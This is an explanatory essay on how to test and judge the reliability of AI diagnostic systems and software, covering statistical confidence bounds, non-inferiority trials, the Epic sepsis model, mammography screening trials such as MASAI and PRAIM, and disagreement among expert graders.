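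Progress slows because frequent faults show up early and rare ones stay hidden. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply carry over the confidence they had before it. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other sources of evidence, including models of a system's structure and good engineering practice, and concluded that combining these raises the reliability that people can demonstrate, but not to ultra-high levels.

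According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest integrity level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The arithmetic in the two 1993 papers applies to any software that testers judge only by its failures, including neural networks, though neither paper is about them. It rules out certifying an opaque flight controller by testing alone, but not a scan model, because a model that missed 1% of cancers would already be very good. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years even at the 10⁻⁹ level. A scan model also receives inputs slowly, and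 a computer could run it on 46,050 scans overnight. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. The hospital would need 46,050 biopsy results to do this.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the testers knew beforehand. If the same model has already done well at five other hospitals, a sixth should arguably need fewer cases. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible error rate before the test, then updates these probabilities using the results. After a good test, the assessor can say that the error rate is 95% likely to be below the bound, which the classical calculation doesn't allow.

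Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible error rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Salako and Zhao trace to a 2011 paper by Bishop and co-authors, the assessor instead states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

For example, suppose earlier tests make an assessor 70% confident that the scan model misses no more than 0.1% of cancers. The hospital needs 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%. Many different sets of beliefs fit that one statement. In the least favourable, there is a 70% chance that the miss rate is exactly 0.1% and a 30% chance that it is just above 1%, where a bad model is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After *n* clean cases, the assessor's confidence in the 1% bound is

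0.7 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.7 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 232 cases, compared with 299 under the rule of three. An assessor who started 90% confident would need 83 cases, and one who started at 50% would need 326.

The entire reduction in test cases comes from the starting confidence. A vendor who is free to set it at 90% instead of 50% can cut the required number of cases by three quarters without testing anything, so the hospital should ask what the figure is based on. Engineers assessing conventional software can base it partly on an analysis of the code. With an opaque model, they have to rely mainly on results from other sites or earlier versions, which may differ from the site and version being assessed.

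### Tests that resemble one another

A manufacturer could produce 46,050 results by sending 50 cracked vials past the camera 921 times each. If the model can't detect hairline cracks and none of the 50 vials has one, the extra passes add almost no information. Similarly, 300 scans from 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 scans from 300 patients, because a tumour that is easy to spot on one scan is usually easy to spot on the next. If the correlation between scans of the same patient is 0.5, the standard correction for ten scans per patient reduces the 300 to about 55 independent cases. The upper bound on the error rate of a model that made no errors in the test then rises from 1.0% to about 5.3%.

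That correction works when the testers know which cases belong together. Often they only suspect that their tests are linked, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much that suspicion can matter. The paper describes the system with two unknown probabilities, the probability that it fails on any given test and the probability that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if the two are equal, but if the second is 1, every test has the same result as the one before. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would then pass a series of any length with a probability of 0.9999.

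In one calculation, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated can claim only that it is below 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times higher.

Further clean tests can even reduce confidence. Suppose the assessor hoped for a failure probability of one in 100,000. A system with that failure rate should fail about ten times in a million tests, so a million clean tests begin to cast doubt on the figure. The other possibility is that the tests can't reveal failures, perhaps because they are all easy or because the scoring misses mistakes. Such tests would give a clean run of any length, so each additional success makes this explanation more likely. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures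 can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none, because they show that the tests can detect at least some failures.

These results describe the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, and correlation matters much less in many of the other cases examined. But it is reasonable to suspect correlation when testing a scan model, because the test scans may all come from one archive and be labelled by the same conventions. The practical remedy is to include a challenge set, such as vials with known hairline cracks or scans with confirmed faint tumours. If the model or the scoring misses them, a clean run on the other tests is weak evidence of safety.

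### Searching for failures

Most random tests are wasted on cases the system handles easily, so testers can instead look for the cases it gets wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish testing that assesses reliability from testing that finds faults in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Fault-finding results don't directly give an error rate, because the testers deliberately chose hard cases.

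Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used a guided search for both purposes. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. A flight simulator produced the images, and they varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. After each round of tests, they fitted a statistical model to predict where the network would fail, then used it to choose three new tests: one where the prediction was most uncertain, one on the predicted border between success and failure, and one inside a region of predicted failure. They favored conditions that were likely in actual flight.

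The search found 571 failures in 999 tests, whereas random sampling would have found about six. To estimate the failure rate, the researchers applied the finished map to a fine grid of angles and distances and weighted each point by how often an aircraft would be in that position. They estimated that the network would miss the runway in about 0.58% of cases, and this figure settled after just over 400 tests. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true failure probability.

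The saving depends on several assumptions. The tester has to know how often each condition occurs, and Moss and colleagues emphasise that their estimate depends heavily on the frequencies they assume. The simulated images must cause the same failures as real ones. Neighbouring conditions must also give similar results, or the map will be wrong between the points tested. The 0.58% figure is a best estimate, not an upper bound like those in the table above.

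A vial manufacturer can meet these conditions fairly well. It can vary crack length and lamp brightness on the real line and measure how often each combination occurs. A hospital can't vary the size and position of a tumour in a living patient, so it would have to insert artificial tumours into scans and show that the model responds to them as it does to real ones. Until it does, a guided search is mainly useful to the hospital for finding weaknesses.

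### Comparing the system with current practice

A 1% bound is an unreasonable requirement if radiologists miss 10% of cancers. Dong and colleagues suggest using an existing regulatory principle, that a new system should be at least as good overall as the people or conventional system it replaces. In medicine, researchers usually test this with a non-inferiority trial.

Before a non-inferiority trial, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of performance they will accept. They then compare the system's miss rate with that of current practice, and conclude that the system is non-inferior only if the upper bound on the difference is below the margin. Finding "no significant difference" in an ordinary trial isn't enough, because a small trial may fail to detect even a large difference.

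Suppose radiologists miss 10% of cancers and the researchers choose a margin of three percentage points. If the model is in fact exactly as good, the number of cancers they need in each group is about

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.03²

or roughly 1,240. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the trial succeeds. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples the number. At a prevalence of 0.5%, even the wider margin means screening almost half a million people across the two groups. The trial is much smaller if the model and the radiologists read the same scans, since only the cancers on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 8% of cancers, about 550 are enough.

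The margin should depend on how much current practice achieves. Suppose 40% of cancers would be found in time without any scan, and radiologists raise this to 90%. With a margin of 50 percentage points, a model that contributed nothing could pass. Researchers therefore make a cautious estimate of the benefit of current practice and require the new system to preserve most of it.

Below that ceiling, the choice depends on what patients get in return. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, a margin of three percentage points allows up to 0.6 more missed cancers per 1,000 patients. Patients might agree to that for an answer the same day instead of six weeks later. If the model is no faster, cheaper or easier to reach than the radiologist, patients have no reason to accept any loss. The researchers must also set the margin before they see the data, or they could choose one the system happens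 to meet.

Non-inferiority trials have two weaknesses that buyers should look for. First, careless work can make success easier, whereas in most trials it makes success harder. If the reference standard is often wrong at random, measured accuracy falls for both the model and the radiologists, and the difference between them shrinks. Second, performance can decline over several generations of models. If each new model is three points worse than the last and researchers compare it only with that predecessor, four generations can lose twelve points without a failed trial.

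### A rule for deciding

None of these tests settles whether to delegate, because a 5% miss rate may be excellent or unacceptable depending on what would happen otherwise. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about robotic surgery: surgeons are known to fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A reasonable rule is to delegate when

(upper bound on the system's error rate × harm per error) + other costs

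is lower than the same sum for the best available alternative. If the system makes several kinds of error, each needs its own term. The harm per error also needs a separate estimate for each side, since a model may miss large tumours that any radiologist would see. And the alternative needs proper measurement. If a hospital has checked its radiologists on only 30 cancers, their upper bound will be high for lack of data, and the model will look better than it should.

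Here is an example with invented figures. A hospital scans 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer, and values the harm of a missed cancer at $100,000. In testing, the model missed 20 of 400 cancers, a miss rate of 5% with an upper bound of 7.2%. The radiologists have a longer record, and the upper bound on their miss rate is 6%. The hospital also pays for either the software or the radiologists' readings, and for following up false alarms. Patients wait six weeks for a radiologist, and the hospital estimates that each week of delay costs $500 for every cancer the radiologist eventually finds.

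| Cost per 1,000 patients | Model | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, at the upper bound | $144,000 | $120,000 |
| Fees and false alarms | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Total without delay | $204,000 | $190,000 |
| Six-week wait | $0 | $56,400 |
| Total with delay | $204,000 | $246,400 |

The hospital should keep its radiologists if there is no queue and delegate if the queue is six weeks long. The two options are equally good at a wait of about a week and a half, so two hospitals with the same model and test results can correctly reach opposite decisions.

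Testing can also prolong the delay. If the hospital tested the model on 1,600 cancers and it still missed 5%, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 6.0% and its total to $180,000, less than the radiologists' even without a queue. But at this hospital's prevalence, finding 1,200 more cancers means scanning 60,000 patients. If they all wait six weeks for a radiologist in the meantime, the extra testing costs about $2.5 million by the figures in the table. A hospital without a queue can run the same test with little harm to its patients, because they still get prompt care from radiologists, which is slightly safer than the model's as far as the current evidence can guarantee.

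Using an upper bound is open to dispute. At its observed miss rate of 5%, the model would cost $160,000 per 1,000 patients, which is less than the radiologists cost even without a queue. Someone who wants only the lowest expected harm would delegate immediately and regard the bound as a bias towards existing practice. The case for the bound is that delegating too early is harder to correct than delegating too late. A hospital that delegates too late can see its queue, but one that delegates too early may not learn about the missed tumours for years, and other hospitals may have installed the same model by then. This argument is weaker for the vial line, where mistakes can become apparent quickly.

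The bound accounts only for chance in which cases the testers drew. If all 400 cancers came from one hospital's scanners, adding 1,200 more from the same scanners would tighten the bound but wouldn't make it any more accurate for a hospital with different scanners.

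## How well do diagnostic systems perform outside the data they were built on?

Researchers have to test a model at other sites, and eventually on patients whose care depends on it, to find out how it will perform on unfamiliar scanners and patients. These tests take longer and cost more as they more closely match how a hospital would use the model.

| Design | What researchers do | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
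|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the finished model on stored cases with known answers | Overfitting, if the developers never saw the cases | Other sites, and disease that nobody found |
| External validation | Do the same with cases from another hospital, country or machine | Dependence on the quirks of the original site | Sites unlike those tested |
| Reader study | Have clinicians judge test cases with and without the software | Output that clinicians can't use | How they behave with real patients and a full waiting room |
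| Silent running | Run the model on current patients but keep its output from affecting care | Broken data feeds and out-of-date cut-offs | What clinicians would do with the output |
| Prospective study | Let clinicians use the model and follow their patients | Failure to fit into working practice | Whether the patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets care with the model | Differences between the groups as the explanation, apart from luck | Other sites, later versions and outcomes nobody measured |

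### From stored scans to live ones

Google's mammography system went through two of these steps in Britain's National Health Service. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers first ran it on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services. They had 39 months of follow-up, long enough for many cancers that radiologists had missed to be diagnosed. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one.

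In a simulation, replacing the second radiologist with the system raised detection by an estimated 17.7%. But the radiologists never saw the system's flags, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have responded.

The system then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The installation worked, but the new mammograms differed enough from the stored ones that the cut-offs needed adjusting. A hospital that had bought the system based on its results on the 115,973 stored mammograms could have started with the wrong cut-off.

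External validation can cover very large populations. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers trained it on 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British research database, and tested it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters. This is good evidence that the model hasn't just learned patterns specific to British medical records, but it doesn't show that receiving a forecast helps people live longer. Fan and colleagues insist on separating a model's capabilities from the clinical evidence for it.

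### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known diagnostic model to fail external validation predicted sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly if untreated. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It scored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

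University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of alerts were for patients who went on to develop sepsis. The model caught only 183 septic patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, the group an early warning could have helped most.

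Much of the gap came from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the study, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh criticised Epic's definition as not very useful to patients, but didn't dispute its calculations. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

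The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so the model did worse than chance in at least one and about as well as advertised in another.

The original model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is simple enough for people to read, but it was hard to check because it was proprietary. Its inputs included antibiotics, so an outsider who had the list might have asked whether the model was warning doctors about patients they were already treating.

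Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which combines many decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems after it went live. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures, and it outperformed the old version at every site.

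However, the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. At those cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

These figures depend on whether the model is evaluated per patient or per score. The per-patient method counts a sepsis case as detected if any score crosses the cut-off before sepsis begins, and a typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. But a nurse looking at one alert wants to know whether the patient will become septic soon. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity at Michigan fell from 60% to 25% and the positive predictive value from 13% to 2%.

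Testing a model that is already in use can also be circular. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which suggests that the effect was small. They didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

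Poor results in outside evaluations led to a better second version of the model. According to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported mammogram reading during actual breast screening. In Sweden, as in most of Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospitals' image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their mammograms, to either this standard double reading or reading with AI.

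In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the program's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of their reading. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

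The hospitals delegated the decision on whether a second radiologist would look at a mammogram, but not the diagnosis itself. At least one radiologist saw every mammogram.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
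| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a randomised trial reported by Hernström and colleagues, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard-reading group and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). The rate of false alarms hardly changed. The software failed to process the images of 342 women in the AI group, who got the standard reading instead. The researchers analysed every woman in her randomly assigned group, so the results include the effect of these failures.

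The main outcome took longer because interval cancers need time to appear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its preset non-inferiority margin of 20%, since the upper bound of 1.18 was below 1.20.

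The trial didn't establish a reduction in later diagnoses, although the announcement *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) described the result as a 12% reduction. Taking the standard group's rate as fixed, the confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more. The trial did establish that hospitals like these can give up nearly half of their readings without a large increase in missed cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

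The trial's findings apply only to similar hospitals. It used four sites in one region of Sweden, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them with long experience. The radiologists also knew which group each mammogram belonged to, and may have read more carefully when nobody else would read it after them.

The trial also tested only one version of the software, 1.7, and hospitals can now buy later ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, which surfaced later, the share stayed at about 45%. A hospital that installs version 2.1 is probably getting software at least as good as the version in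 the Swedish trial, but no randomised trial has confirmed this.

### What PRAIM adds without randomisation

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, which came from Vara, a company that employed some of the study's authors (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

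The software did a different job from Transpara. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and if a radiologist judged an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists had used the software.

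Radiologists could choose which viewer to use, and their choices shifted cancers into the comparison group. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and its tag, and gave the most weight to those about equally likely to end up in either group.

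| | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, corrected | Without AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group had more false alarms. After correction, it had slightly fewer recalls and 17.6% more cancers found. The correction is sensible, and the result held up under several other methods. The team also analysed the data as if the software had been a placebo and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. No correction can account for a reason that nobody recorded, and the direction of two of the three results here depends on the correction, whereas MASAI's results are its raw counts.

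PRAIM is still useful because it covers a range of sites, machines and readers that MASAI lacks. Detection rose in both studies, although they used the software in quite different ways. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the models, so the German figures describe a changing product, as a buyer would also experience.

### More cancers found, and better health

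Finding more cancers helps patients only if treatment works better when it starts earlier. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery, and perhaps radiation, with no benefit to the patient.

The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, whose cells haven't spread beyond the duct where they started. In PRAIM, there was one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. About 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers wasn't statistically significant. MASAI's results look better, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

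MASAI assigned women to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had found 420 in the AI group (338 at screening and 82 afterwards) and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer later on. The 65 extra cancers may be ones that standard reading would have caught at the next screening, in which case earlier treatment might help, or some may be overdiagnosed. Results from later screening rounds should help distinguish between these explanations.

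Detecting harmless tumours also raises measured sensitivity. Suppose the software had prevented no interval cancers and had only added 65 harmless tumours to the 262 that standard reading found. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%, which is more than half of the improvement the trial reported.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. He finds the same gap in colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre. A second trial, with 1,058 patients, also found more adenomas, but neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer of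 them got bowel cancer.

It is hard to demand that evaluations measure deaths, because deaths are rare in a screened population and take years to accumulate, by which time the vendor has replaced the software. Interval cancers are a reasonable compromise, because they are harmful in themselves and appear within two years. But many evaluations don't report any patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of such systems in use, of which five reported patient-level results and eight reported effects on clinicians.

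### Language models on paper and with patients

Much of the evidence for language models comes from written cases, the equivalent of a reader study. Someone has already questioned the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what didn't matter. Each case also has a known diagnosis, which many primary care patients never get.

Results on written cases vary greatly with who takes part. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial that randomised 68 medical students to work with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it chose correctly. Doctors gained less in an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews. Those with access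 to GPT-4, a model long since superseded, scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors got almost no benefit from a model that was more accurate than they were on these written cases.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the strongest test on patients so far, a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, to use the electronic record with or without a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

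Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the language model group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval includes anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

They also called the assistance safe because the experts attributed no serious adverse event to it. This is reassuring about common harms, but by the rule of three, zero events among about 4,700 patients is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 1,560, even if the patients were independent of one another. At that rate, a clinic network with a million visits a year would have more than 600 such events.

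*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from a system that 16 Kenyan clinics used in 2024. The system's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of encounters, but the reviewers judged some of it actively harmful in 7.8%. A test that scored the system only against guidelines would have missed nearly all of this harmful advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The advice also led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters. The study had no comparison group, so the system's net effect on patients can't be determined from these counts.

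Small audits can easily miss harms rarer than these. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of its AI Consult system before developing a second. An audit of that size can still help improve a product, and Penda used the findings to rethink when the software should interrupt a clinician.

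### Evidence for a system acting alone

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a language model that questioned patients by text chat in a primary care practice and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although it had no access to the patients' records. This result justifies a larger trial, but a feasibility study in one practice can't show that patients would be as well off with AMIE in place of a doctor.

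*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a larger trial, in which researchers randomised 2,069 patients in two health centres to use the PreA chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to a specialist. PreA took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used it alone, at 3.1 minutes against 4.4, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. The researchers concluded that PreA can operate autonomously, because patients did as well without staff help as with it. But every patient then saw a specialist, so the trial shows that PreA can collect information unsupervised but did not test what would happen if it sent people home.

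Most of the evidence in medicine doesn't show how well systems perform without a clinician. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, and Gommers said the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists. One exception is eye screening for people with diabetes, where developers tested a system on the task it would perform alone.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that Vara's software tagged as normal, which were more than half of the total. In their estimate, detection would still be 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would be 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that tag, and the estimate counts all 20 as missed.

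That count is probably too low. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, against 30 seconds on those without a tag, and the tag may have made them look less carefully. In the comparison group, radiologists reading without the software's support found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it would have tagged normal. That is nearly twice the rate in the group read with the software's support, though the numbers are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read in which viewer. Neither count includes cancers that both radiologists missed. Those will emerge only as interval cancers or at the next screening, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that finding them will take two to three years of follow-up.

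## What counts as a correct judgement when experts disagree?

A biopsy usually shows whether a scan model was right about a tumour, so testers can count its errors. But a hospital might also want a system to decide how soon a patient with chest pain should see a doctor, or whether a frail 80-year-old should have surgery. No laboratory test can show whether those decisions are right, so the hospital has to ask doctors, who often disagree.

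In HealthBench, a large test of medical language models, physicians judged whether the models' answers met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases, most of which had two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of all cases and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which concordance was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, the borderline category.

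Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in pass and fail marks, so replacing a few harsh graders wouldn't help much. By contrast, 81.8% of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Testers can therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, but only slightly, since these flaws explained about 3% of the variation.

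### Substitutes for a reference standard

The simplest substitute is a majority vote. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each doctor finds it 85% of the time. If three doctors make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all three learned the same mistaken rule in training, the vote repeats the mistake. And if the question has no single right answer, the vote only shows which option was more popular.

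A majority label also leaves out how close the vote was. Six doctors against four produce the same label as ten against none, so a system is penalised as much for agreeing with the four as for making an obvious mistake. Gitau points to soft labels as an alternative, which would record the first case as 60% to 40%. The lost information can matter a great deal for a diagnosis such as myeloma, the blood cancer in his example, which requires plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. If one specialist counts 18 plasma cells in 200 and another counts 22, only the second count meets the threshold.

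A panel that discusses each case can catch an oversight, such as a drug interaction that only one member noticed. But members may also defer to the most senior person, in which case the panel's verdict reflects only one opinion. If members write down their answers before the discussion, testers can at least see how much they disagreed at first.

Testers can also leave the right answer undecided and check whether the system disagrees with doctors more than doctors disagree with one another. This suits a system that only needs to match ordinary practice, but it undervalues a better one. Two of the doctors who are right 85% of the time would agree with each other on about 75% of cases. A perfect system would agree with either of them on only 85%, so it would appear to be wrong 15% of the time.

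The result also depends on which doctors the testers choose. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, ask whether the baseline should be average or expert physicians, generalists or subspecialists. A system could match a family doctor on chest pain and fall well short of a cardiologist. (The FDA has made proposals on comparators, which a later section covers.)

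A patient's outcome depends on the treatment, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma, so it is a less objective test of a judgement than it seems. If a doctor admits a patient whom the system would have sent home, and the patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the admission was necessary. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the system's advice with patients whose doctors overruled it doesn't show whose judgement was better, because doctors probably overrule it more often for sicker patients. Randomly assigning patients to the system's decision or the doctor's shows which works better on average, but researchers still have to decide which outcomes to count and how much each one matters.

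### Measuring agreement

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Language models answered clinician-written questions about real health records, and another model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers against clinicians' reference answers. Two board-certified clinicians scored 100 of the same answers to check this AI judge. One accepted answers whose core matched the reference and passed 26%. The other required complete substantive agreement and passed 13%, while the AI judge passed 14%.

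Two graders can have similar pass rates without passing the same answers. Basu's figures imply the following table for the AI judge and the lenient clinician.

| | Clinician passes | Clinician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge passes | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| AI judge fails | 13 | 73 | 86 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

They agree on 86 answers, but two graders who fail most answers will often agree by chance. If they marked at random while keeping their pass rates, they would agree on

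0.14 × 0.26 + 0.86 × 0.74 = 0.673

or about 67% of answers. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually achieve:

κ = (0.86 − 0.673) ÷ (1 − 0.673) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A judge that failed every answer would agree with this clinician 74% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

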